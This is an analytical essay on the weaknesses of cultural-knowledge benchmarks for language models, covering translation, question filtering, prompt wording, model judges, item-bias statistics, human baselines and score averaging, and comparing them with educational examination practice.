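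The mix of subjects matters too. Humanities account for 56 per cent of the culturally sensitive questions, and science, technology and mathematics for only 3 per cent. Among the other questions, the shares are 10 and 45 per cent. A model that is bad at mathematics could therefore rise in the culturally sensitive ranking without knowing more about any culture. Models scored higher on the culturally sensitive questions, probably because so few of them cover science. In a smaller test with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored lower on the culturally sensitive ones. Singh and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the two scores separately, but a fair comparison would also need the same mix of subjects in both sets.

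Translation quality also varies between languages. The team first translated the questions with Google Translate. Professional reviewers then changed 38.5 per cent of the questions they checked in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, while volunteers changed 17.7 per cent in 11 other languages, including Amharic and Sinhala. Singh and colleagues think the professionals probably had more time and resources. If so, more mistakes remain in the volunteers' languages, and models lose marks there for the translation program's errors. Another 16 languages rely on machine translation alone.

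Writing new questions from local sources avoids the translation problem, but test-makers still have to choose which facts to ask about. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) reports that models were more accurate on questions based on English articles or on knowledge that had spread into English. This may be partly because topics with an English article are better known and so easier. Still, a test-maker who prefers facts that colleagues abroad can check in English will tend to pick facts that models get right more often.

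### Keeping only the hard questions

According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 local experts, including journalists, poets, professors and a chess grandmaster, wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages for IndQA, the company's test of Indian culture. They also wrote a rubric for each question that assigns points to each criterion. For example, if a rubric gives five points for explaining a ritual's meaning, three for naming its region and two for mentioning a local variation, an answer that explains the meaning and mentions a variation scores 70 per cent. A model checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Writing the questions and rubrics gives Indian specialists much more control over the standard than a translated American exam does.

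However, OpenAI kept a question only if most of its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) failed to answer it acceptably. This kind of filtering can make equally good models look very different. Suppose models A and B can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and their errors are unrelated. If the test-makers discard every question that A answers correctly, A will score zero on the remaining 400, while B will get about 240 right, or 60 per cent.

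OpenAI's filter has a weaker effect because it used several models, and models from different companies tend to fail many of the same questions. But the effect is in the same direction, and OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could disadvantage all of its models relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to measure progress within a family of models, and reports that its models have improved significantly over time. The filter probably exaggerates this improvement, because it removed questions that the older models could answer, whereas GPT-5 was used for only some of the filtering. GPT-5 may well be much better on Indian culture, but some of its lead over GPT-4o comes from how OpenAI chose the questions.

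Filtering can also hide differences between cultures. If models know more about Hindi-speaking regions than about Odisha, a state in eastern India, the filter will remove more questions in Hindi than in Odia. The remaining questions in both languages will be ones that models find hard, so the two scores could be similar even if models answer ordinary questions much better in Hindi. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across languages simply because the questions are different.

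### Small changes in wording

Tests of values are especially sensitive to how researchers present the options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, for example by putting "not at all important" first instead of "very important". They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option.

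Both changes shifted the answers, even though neither affects the meaning of a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. A researcher who reports that a model's values are closest to Germany's, for example, could therefore have got a different result by listing the options in reverse.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model favoured some of the 11 countries over others when it had to choose between saving people from two of them, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

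Khan and colleagues argue that the forced choice largely produced the apparent ranking of countries. They may be right, but the neutral answers are not necessarily more revealing. Developers train models to say that all lives are equally valuable, and a model could have learned to say so while still favouring some lives over others when it has no neutral option. The experiment does show that neither format alone can establish what a model values.

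Questions with a factual answer should be less sensitive to the order of the options, because a model that has learned the answer can pick it out anywhere in the list. But the ArabCulture scores showed that format still affects results on these questions.

### When the question names no country

To show which country a model defaults to, a question must not name one. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 such questions, including "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages for *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They told eight models to choose a place themselves and answer briefly.

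The models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. The share of references to these countries ranged from 43 per cent for Cohere's Command R to 78 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan and the United States were the most common. Five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned both equally often.

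"Obsessed" is an exaggeration for most languages, since across all of them there were only about five references to Japan per 100 questions, but in English there were about 27. An English speaker who asks for an example of a custom from anywhere in the world is quite likely to get a Japanese one.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The earlier versions spread their answers more evenly across countries. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish the intermediate stages, the biggest change came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because it used only English and the earlier versions needed differently worded prompts.

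Users often forget to mention their country when they ask a chatbot a question. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency phone number is or when the tax year ends. They had the questions translated into 12 languages and collected the answers for 49 places. In languages other than English, the correct answer for the United States appeared in about 50 per cent of responses, when it should have appeared in about 26 per cent because other countries sometimes share it.

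This measure probably overstates the bias somewhat, because a response that lists several countries' answers is more likely to include the American one. The most common problem, found in 17.5 per cent of responses, was that models gave a correct local answer but added the American one unnecessarily. In 6.5 per cent, the American answer replaced the local one, which is much more serious for someone who needs to call an ambulance.

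Mor-Lan and colleagues also found large differences between countries that share a language. In Spanish, models gave the answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than expected, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. A model could get full marks on a test that names Honduras, but still give Hondurans the Mexican answer when they don't name their country.

The two studies point to different default countries, probably because they cover different subjects. A large part of the first study's question set is about food, arts and customs, for which Japan is famous, while the second study's is about laws, dates and measurements.

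### Model judges

Multiple-choice answers are simple to grade. For short answers, a program may look for an exact match, which can penalise languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. *WikiOriginQA*'s exact-match grading rejected some correct answers about Japan because of how they were translated or how the model had converted Japanese characters into Latin letters. The same Japanese surname can be written Ono, Ohno or Ōno, for example.

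Most researchers use a language model to judge longer answers, and several recent studies have compared these model judges with people from the culture. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) did so for AI-generated stories about five African communities. For the Luo, all five judges' scores correlated closely with those of the community's representatives (0.82 to 0.89). For the Xichangana, representatives rated the stories 24.5 on average, while the judges gave them between 60 and 69. For the Kikuyu, two of the judges scored the stories 14 to 16 points lower than the representatives did.

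The judges scored stories about the Xichangana higher than the community's representatives did, and stories about the Kikuyu lower. Their scores could therefore make a model appear to write better stories about the Xichangana than about the Kikuyu when the communities themselves think the opposite. If the judges had scored every community too high by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. The human scores for the Xichangana are less certain because the representatives often disagreed with each other, but this disagreement can't easily explain why the judges' scores were so much higher on average.

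*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares a Gemini 2.0 Flash judge with a human annotator on 1,238 answers about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. Each answer could earn up to two points per criterion:

| Criterion | Annotator's average | Judge's average | Correlation | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity (accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 60% |
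| Representational richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Language quality | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.89 | 91% |
| Pragmatic proficiency | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.88 | 22% |

The judge was reliable on language but not on culture. It gave about ten times as many points for accuracy as the annotator did, though the size of this difference is uncertain because a single annotator may be unusually strict. In the last row, the judge put the answers in nearly the same order as the annotator but usually gave them a different score, about 0.8 points higher on average. A researcher who reported only the high correlation would miss this difference.

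Judges also find some cultural mistakes harder to detect than others. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 long answers. In one Indonesian story, a model described jasmine as a pleasant smell of the city, but many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. In a story set in Bangladesh, the characters met in a coffee shop, although local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

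The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 per cent of the errors, and 46 per cent of the passages it marked were real errors. The six best judges found 38 to 69 per cent of factual errors, but only 19 to 31 per cent of the cases where an answer left out something essential about the culture. Another native speaker would also miss some errors, so these figures need a human comparison. But they suggest that a judge will be too generous to an answer that contains no false statements but still seems wrong to local readers.

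Other results are more favourable to model judges. In Vo and Koyejo's study, three graders mostly agreed with GPT-5 and agreed fairly well with each other. However, the answers came from datasets that together cover well over 100 countries, and three people can't belong to all of these cultures. The agreement shows that GPT-5 can apply a written rubric much as careful readers do, not that it judges as a local person would. The largest group of strong disagreements, 38 per cent, involved distinctions between subgroups.

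A model judge that disagrees with most human raters is also not always wrong. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether a chatbot had behaved badly in short scenes, for example by stereotyping someone. Four model judges rated the same scenes, and they agreed most with the majority in countries where people agreed with each other, such as Nigeria. Each country had only five raters, so a majority could be as small as three people, and a judge that agreed with the other two would not be clearly wrong.

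### Looking for unfair questions

The standard way to find questions that put one group at a disadvantage is to compare candidates of equal ability from different groups. Examiners can't just compare the groups' results, since one group may have learned more about the subject. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call an overall difference between groups "impact". Differential item functioning is the difference that remains between candidates of equal ability.

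A common way to detect differential item functioning is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer (1986) applied to test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. Examiners sort candidates into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and compare the two groups within each band.

Suppose pupils from two regions take a mathematics test that includes an item about how cricket is scored. Cricket is popular in only one of the regions.

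| Ability band | First region: right (A) | First region: wrong (B) | Second region: right (C) | Second region: wrong (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The odds of success are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the comparisons from all the bands, where N is the number of pupils in a band:

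Odds ratio = sum of (A × D ÷ N) ÷ sum of (B × C ÷ N)

- In the lower band, A × D ÷ N is 40 × 75 ÷ 200 = 15, and B × C ÷ N is 60 × 25 ÷ 200 = 7.5.
- In the higher band, they are 80 × 20 ÷ 160 = 10 and 20 × 40 ÷ 160 = 5.

The odds ratio is therefore 25 ÷ 12.5 = 2. Equally able pupils have twice the odds of success if they come from the first region rather than the second, so the examiners should probably rewrite the item without cricket.

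Now suppose that pupils in both regions got the item right 40 per cent of the time in the lower band and 80 per cent in the higher one. The first region would still do better overall, by 60 per cent to 55, because more of its pupils are in the higher band. But the odds ratio would be 1, so there would be no sign that the item is unfair.

An odds ratio far from 1 doesn't prove that an item is unfair, either. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls such a difference necessary but not sufficient for bias. If the examination were about cricket, the first region's advantage would be what the examiners wanted to measure.

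### Why the method doesn't transfer directly

The procedure compares groups of people, and a language model doesn't belong to any such group. Researchers can instead compare groups of models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, sorts models into three ability bands and compares groups of models within each. But researchers would learn little about culture by grouping models by their developers' countries, because a model from a French company isn't equivalent to a French candidate.

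Another option is to compare versions of the same question in different languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using 103 fairly small models and 400 questions from Global MMLU, each in seven languages. They put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of the questions whose relative difficulty varied least between languages. They then looked for other questions that were harder or easier in another language than in English, after allowing for that language's overall difficulty.

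They found that the differences came from particular questions and were not spread evenly across a language. The order of difficulty was also more consistent for science and medicine (0.65) than for other subjects (0.56), on a measure where 1 means the same order in every language. This method could help test-makers find bad translations or questions that depend on American knowledge.

Dhar and colleagues' method can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. If all 400 questions were slightly harder in Swahili because the whole test assumes familiarity with American life, the method would count this as the general difficulty of Swahili. Ordinary examinations have the same weakness, because examiners who match candidates by total score assume that the test as a whole is fair.

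Another problem is that tests of cultural knowledge usually have separate questions for each country. An odds ratio cannot compare an item about Ethiopian holidays with one about American street food, because the two have nothing in common. Researchers could give both items to people from both countries, but Ethiopians would do better on the first because they know more about Ethiopian culture, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

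### Comparing a model with local people

A human baseline can help to separate what a model doesn't know from how hard the questions are. Suppose a model and local people take a test about each of two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 85% | 65% |
| Local people's score | 95% | 70% |
| Gap | 10 points | 5 points |
| Model's errors for each local error | 3 | 1.2 |

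The model scores 20 points higher on country A than on country B, but its accuracy is closer to that of local people in country B. It makes only slightly more mistakes than local people do there, and three times as many as local people do in country A. The questions about country B are evidently harder, and this accounts for much of the 20-point difference, which a headline would probably present as a large gap in the model's knowledge.

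RegioZH includes human scores that allow this kind of comparison. The best model scored about eight points lower on Malaysia than on Taiwan, but the gap between its score and that of local people was only three points larger for Malaysia.

The comparison depends on why local people score only 70 per cent in country B. The questions may be about obscure facts, or local people may disagree about the answers. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case the model's low score is weak evidence about its knowledge. The local score also depends on who took the test. If they were students in the capital and the questions were about farming, other people in the country might have scored 90 per cent, and the model would be much further behind them.

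Small tests also make the result uncertain. The two gaps differ by five points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 questions per country. It would take roughly 900 questions per country to be reasonably sure the difference is real, far more than many benchmarks have. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the model and local people tend to get the same questions wrong.

A small gap also doesn't mean that the model is good enough to rely on. A person in country B who asks it similar questions will get a wrong answer about a third of the time. The gap is useful for judging whether a developer has neglected a country, but the raw score is a better guide to how often users will get wrong answers to such questions.

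### What averages hide

Developers usually combine the scores for all countries into one number. Suppose two models take a test that covers five countries, with equally hard questions about each:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Country 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Model Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Model X ranks first, but people in the fifth country would be much better off with model Y. Reporting the lowest score next to the average would show this.

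The average also depends on how much each country counts. If developers count every question equally, countries with more questions have more influence, and these are often the countries where writers are easiest to find. If they weight countries by population, a model can get every question about Iceland wrong with no visible effect on its score. Counting every country equally avoids both problems, but gives Iceland as much weight as India.

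A score for India alone would also be an average. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 515 questions about everyday life from five regions of India. Only 39.4 per cent of the questions had the same answer in all five. When a question didn't specify a region, models chose answers from Central and North India 30 to 40 per cent more often than expected, and those from the East and West less often. A test with a single Indian answer key could reward this bias if most of the people who wrote the key came from Central and North India.

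### When developers aim for the score

Averages matter more once developers try to raise them. Model X's developer could raise its average from 87 to 89 per cent either by raising the fifth country's score from 55 to 65 or by raising the other four from 95 to 97.5. If the fifth country has little text online, the second option may well be cheaper, but it would leave the people the model serves worst no better off.

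Developers who want a high score on translated MMLU have an incentive to teach their models more about the United States. This could raise a model's Swahili score without teaching it anything about East Africa. Singh and colleagues warn that models could fit the test's cultural biases too closely, and that multilingual evaluation could come to follow the standards of a few cultures.

Developers also have little reason to teach a model about minorities or regional customs if the answer key contains only the most popular answer.

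Model judges can make this worse, because developers use them in training as well as in tests. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of judges that grade images and text, points out that a judge's cultural leaning can become part of the score and then influence the next round of training. A developer who relied on the judges that gave the Xichangana stories more than 60 points would see little reason to improve the stories. Training with those judges would also reward the model for writing more stories like these, which the community rates at about 25.

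## Why does cultural evaluation lag behind educational assessment?

Cultural benchmarks probably use cognitive levels less than benchmarks of school subjects do, but the gap is narrow, because few benchmarks of school subjects use them well either. Cultural benchmarks also clearly lack the quality checks that examiners carry out. Most other benchmarks for language models lack these checks too, so culture can't be the only reason.

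### Levels in benchmarks of school subjects

One of the most detailed examples, *EduEval* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), comes from Chinese schooling. It combines Bloom's taxonomy with Webb's Depth of Knowledge, a four-level scale of how demanding a task is. Comparing two prices and comparing two poems are both analysis in Bloom's terms, but comparing the poems usually takes deeper thought, a difference Webb's scale is meant to capture. *EduEval* also adds a level for ethics, which Ma and colleagues thought neither scheme covered well enough.

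| EduEval level | Bloom's levels | Webb's depth | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Lower-order | 1–2 | 1,400 |
| Understanding | Lower-order | 1–2 | 3,200 |
| Application | Apply, analyse, evaluate | 3 | 2,600 |
| Reasoning | Apply, analyse, evaluate | 3 | 2,000 |
| Creativity | Create | 4 | 200 |
| Ethics | – | – | 1,750 |

Most of EduEval's items come from real examinations, pupils' essays and classroom transcripts, and 12 education experts helped to label them. EduEval improves on the Hakka test because, at the creativity level, models have to write something, such as a lesson plan, instead of choosing between four options, but it has only 200 of these tasks.

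Ma and colleagues report that all models do worse as tasks become more complex. Their own figures only partly support this. The table gives the average scores of their 14 models on the multiple-choice tasks that exist for every stage of schooling:

| Stage | Recall | Understanding | Problem solving | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 64% | 71% | 55% | 51% |
| Junior secondary | 65% | 69% | 68% | 66% |
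| Senior secondary | 69% | 70% | 57% | 63% |

In junior secondary school, scores at the four levels are within four points of each other. At every stage, models did better at understanding than at recall, though sometimes only slightly, as they did in the closed-book Hakka tests. The tasks also cover different subjects. Primary recall is mainly about mathematics and Chinese, while junior recall includes science, geography and history, so some of the differences between levels may be due to subject.

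There are a few other benchmarks of this kind. K-12EduBench, by Ye, Zhou and colleagues, tests models' subject knowledge, problem solving and grasp of educational goals. Huber and Niklaus (2025) mention two more, for law and science, in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*. But Ma and colleagues complain that the main Chinese benchmarks still consist mostly of low-level questions. The four levels in one of them, C-Eval, are stages of education, from middle school to professional examinations, rather than kinds of thinking.

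Cultural benchmarks with cognitive levels seem to be rarer still. The Hakka test is the clearest example, and BloomBench and GaoYao are partial ones. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 277 cultural benchmarks by topic, language and region, but not by cognitive level, so it can't show how many others there are.

### Two surveys of general benchmarks

If only cultural benchmarks neglected the higher levels, the neglect would need a cultural explanation. Two surveys of general benchmarks suggest that it doesn't.

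Huber and Niklaus collected the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had used to present their models, and divided them into 43 tasks. Two computer scientists with no training in education sorted the tasks separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model sort the roughly 247,000 questions in 23 benchmarks one at a time.

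| Level | Huber and Niklaus (tasks out of 43) | Zhang, Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1 | Dominant, with understanding |
| Understand | 11 | Dominant, with remembering |
| Apply | 15 | Common in exam-style benchmarks |
| Analyse | 16 | Rare, except in exam-style benchmarks |
| Evaluate | 0 | Rare, except in exam-style benchmarks |
| Create | 0 | Largely missing |

Both surveys found that benchmarks hardly ever require models to create anything. They disagree about whether recall is almost absent or one of the two most common levels, and about whether analysis is the largest group or a neglected one. Zhang, Ying and colleagues seem to have missed this disagreement, because they cite Huber and Niklaus as finding a marked deficit in analysis.

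The surveys disagree partly because they cover different benchmarks. Huber and Niklaus also gave each task a single label, although they admit that the biology questions in MMLU range from simple recall to complex reasoning. But the labels differ even for the same material. Huber and Niklaus class the word problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, as "applying", while Zhang, Ying and colleagues report that "remembering" and "understanding" dominate the mathematics benchmarks, which include GSM8K.

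There are reasons to doubt both sets of labels. The only task that Huber and Niklaus class as remembering is counting the objects in a list, such as the vegetables somebody has, which hardly tests memory. Their labels agreed fairly well with those of four language models (0.63 on average, where 1 is perfect), but they don't report how often the two human labellers agreed before their discussion. Zhang, Ying and colleagues report at least 90 per cent agreement with human experts, but they counted labels one level apart as agreeing. Under that rule, somebody who labelled everything "apply" would agree with Huber and Niklaus on 42 of their 43 tasks.

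The shortage of creative tasks is therefore a general problem. It is less clear whether general benchmarks neglect recall. If Huber and Niklaus are right that they do, cultural benchmarks, which largely test recall, cover a skill that general benchmarks leave out.

### Quality checks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024, searched for relevant terms, and used a language model and then 29 expert reviewers to reduce the set to 445. The practices they recorded correspond roughly to the steps that examiners follow:

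| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks | Rough counterpart in examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | Defining the construct |
| Giving evidence that it measures this | 53.4% | Validation |
| Comparing models with people | 32.4% | Trying out items on pupils |
| Using statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% | Checking reliability |

Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning, like that of cultural competence, is contested. These shares are approximate because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 articles reached only moderate agreement, at 0.52.

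Cultural benchmarks don't obviously do worse than this. CulturalBench, RegioZH, Global PIQA, ArabCulture and NormAd all include some kind of human score, although some of these scores are unreliable. INCLUDE, CulturALL, SocialCC and the Hakka test have none. Five out of nine is better than 32 per cent, but nine well-known benchmarks are not a representative sample.

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) applies these checks to NormAd's "neutral" stories, in which the rule is irrelevant to what the character does. It points out that a model has to decide both whether the rule applies and whether the character followed it, but can give only one answer. If the prompt names only a country, the model never sees the rule, so it has no sound basis for deciding whether the rule applies. In one neutral story, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving. The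 hidden rule is about dressing neatly, and the prompt names Peru, although the story is based on Austrian etiquette.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65 per cent when given only the country. It got none of the 797 neutral stories right, but about 94 per cent of the other 1,818. A developer who saw only the overall score would seriously underestimate the model's knowledge of etiquette.

Ordinary item statistics would have exposed the problem. The two strongest models got 0 and 1 per cent of the neutral stories right, while two of the smallest got about 12 per cent, which examiners would have treated as a warning sign.

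Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend separate scores for deciding whether a rule applies and whether the character broke it. This worked for the two strongest models, but the five small ones still tended to say that a rule didn't apply when the character had broken it. Asking about the two decisions separately therefore doesn't always measure them independently.

Other audits support this conclusion. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports systematic faults in even widely used Arabic benchmarks, many of which surfaced only when two models disagreed about an item. *Lost in Benchmarks?* applies item response theory to mainstream benchmarks because leaderboards contradict each other and don't distinguish well between the best models.

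Taking questions from an examination doesn't give a benchmark the examination's checks, either. Ma and colleagues converted many school questions to a four-option format, writing new wrong options where necessary. They then tried the questions on three language models and reviewed the questions that were extremely easy or hard. They describe no trial with pupils, so what examiners knew about the original questions may not hold for the new versions.

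### Reasons that are specific to culture

School benchmarks start from a curriculum, so Ma and colleagues could collect questions that already belonged to a subject and a school stage. No authority sets a syllabus for knowledge of Malaysia. This probably explains much of the difference in how school and cultural benchmarks use levels. Levels are still possible without a curriculum, and the Hakka team used an encyclopedia instead. Romanou and colleagues sorted the questions in INCLUDE by subject and region rather than by kind of thinking, even though the questions came from real examinations.

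Dev and colleagues have drafted something like a syllabus, with 13 topics under three headings: what people produce, what they do, and what they know and value. They drew on existing benchmarks and social theory, relied heavily on thought experiments about national and regional cultures, and had some of their own team review the list. Test-makers could use it to notice missing topics, but not to decide how much each topic should count. Medical schools can agree on the share of exam questions about surgery, but cultural testing has no comparable body to decide how much of a test about Malaysia should be about weddings.

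Cultural benchmarks also have no agreed population. A medical examination is for final-year students, but a cultural benchmark needs both a group whose answers set the standard and a group of users the model is supposed to serve. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) distinguishes bias in a test's questions, which may carry one culture's assumptions about knowledge, from bias in the choice of people who judge what counts as a good answer, who may not represent the model's users.

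Researchers often use language or nationality as a substitute for culture, but even these can be hard to establish. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to assign regions to 30.9 billion web documents from their addresses and succeeded for only 26 per cent. They then compared a sample of their most confident labels with the server's location and the region stated on the page. Where all three were available, they agreed only 9 per cent of the time.

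Uncertainty about who belongs to a culture makes it hard to choose a representative sample of people or texts, but test-makers can still define a narrower group, as ArabCulture and RegioZH did. This uncertainty also does not justify leaving out margins of error.

Local experts are expensive and sometimes hard to find. CulturALL relied on a single volunteer for most languages, whereas OpenAI could recruit a large panel for IndQA. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each of 500 questions in five languages by whether it required cultural knowledge, and the researchers used GPT-5.2 for automatic labelling. Cost therefore explains small expert panels and human baselines quite well, but not why cheap checks are missing. Singh, Pathak and colleagues found the fault in NormAd by testing seven models, without collecting any new human judgments.

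### Reasons that apply to most benchmarks

Researchers prefer answers that a program can mark. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3 per cent of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, while 17.1 per cent used model judges and 13.0 per cent used human ratings. This preference probably best explains the shortage of creative tasks. Huber and Niklaus point out that creative work has no obvious maximum score. Researchers can show that people prefer one model's advice to another's, but they cannot show that it is the best advice possible.

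EduEval's creative tasks show how difficult the alternative is. A GPT model graded the lesson plans, and all 14 models scored between 84.6 and 90.4. A Chinese version of Llama 2, the weakest model overall, scored 85.4, slightly more than GPT-4o. When the prompts included three examples, the scores fell to between 20.6 and 59.0. Ma and colleagues think the examples restricted the models' creativity. A drop this large could also mean the grading depended too heavily on the format of the answers.

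Automatic scoring makes item statistics easier to calculate, because researchers already have every model's answer to every question. It therefore doesn't justify leaving out quality checks.

Publication incentives may explain more of that gap. An examining body has to defend its results to candidates and run the test again the next year, whereas researchers can publish a benchmark, report that models do badly on it and turn to other work. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, cites a review that lists misaligned incentives among the main shortcomings of benchmarking. But the evidence is mostly indirect, since low rates of checking could equally come from a lack of time or training.

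Some researchers do maintain their benchmarks, but corrections need testing too. NormAd, for example, has a corrected version with 219 rewritten stories. Singh, Pathak and colleagues ran a rough automatic check on these stories and found that ten appeared to give away whether the behaviour was acceptable, compared with one before the rewriting.

Lack of contact with other disciplines is another plausible cause. Computer scientists sorted the tasks in Huber and Niklaus's survey, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that cultural benchmarks often rely on ideas that anthropologists abandoned long ago. This is changing. Dev and colleagues define cultural intelligence using a method from measurement theory, and several recent audits cite a 1955 article on construct validity by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. But involving experts isn't enough, since EduEval had education experts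 and still wasn't trialled with pupils.

Finally, researchers may doubt that levels designed for people apply to language models. They have good reason to:

- *E-EVAL* (2024), another benchmark of Chinese schooling, found that models could master higher-order knowledge without mastering lower-order knowledge.
- Thirteen of EduEval's 14 models recalled senior secondary material better than primary material.
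- Studies that Huber and Niklaus review give conflicting results. One found no significant difference between lower and higher levels, another found most errors at the two lowest levels, and two found that models struggled most in the middle.
- Huber and Niklaus trained a classifier on 21,380 learning goals. It sorted new goals accurately, but its labels for benchmark tasks agreed with those of people and other models little better than chance.

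Some evidence does suggest that the levels reflect some real differences between tasks. When Zhang, Ying and colleagues trained a small model on higher-order questions, its score for analysing rose from 76 to 82 per cent. Training on lower-order questions improved understanding more. But training on questions from all the levels lowered every score, which the taxonomy gives no reason to expect.

These doubts are justified, but they apply equally to cultural and school benchmarks, so they can't explain why cultural benchmarks use levels less. Ma and colleagues also used levels despite these doubts.

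### Should cultural tests borrow from schools at all?

School taxonomies may be the wrong basis for cultural tests. Teachers use them to plan what pupils should learn next, but a user who needs help with an apology doesn't care whether the task counts as applying or evaluating. Dev and colleagues' stages of sensing, scoping and fluency fit the user's problem better because they describe what a model has to do with a request.

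Bloom's order could also lead developers to undervalue recall. Recall is the lowest level, but it was the hardest for models answering questions about the Hakka from memory, and a model that knows little about a small community can't serve it well. Test-makers who moved on to "higher" questions might stop measuring the most serious gap. They could end up, as the Hakka team did, with questions that require little knowledge of the culture.

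Schools are not neutral authorities on culture either. The Chinese student contest rewards compliance with the country's political system, and a ministry's syllabus may leave out minorities. Culture is hard even for examiners to test, as PISA's reliance on self-reports about attitudes shows.

These are strong objections to copying the hierarchy, but they apply less to using its categories. A test-maker can cross topics with tasks, as in a two-way blueprint, without ranking the tasks. If researchers use Bloom's levels, they should report how often people independently assign a question to exactly the same level.

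For testing cultural knowledge, educational examiners' methods are more useful than their taxonomies. Without needing a theory of how models think, test-makers could set each topic's share of the test before anyone writes a question, calculate whether strong models do better than weak ones on each item, and publish margins of error.

They could also try out the questions on local people who didn't help write them. If 30 people each answered 100 questions at one a minute, the trial would take 50 hours of participants' time per culture. The margin of error for each question would be up to 18 percentage points, which is too wide to measure its difficulty precisely but narrow enough to reveal an answer that most local people reject. In places such as Bangladesh, where Chiu and colleagues struggled to find participants, even a trial this small would require better recruitment.
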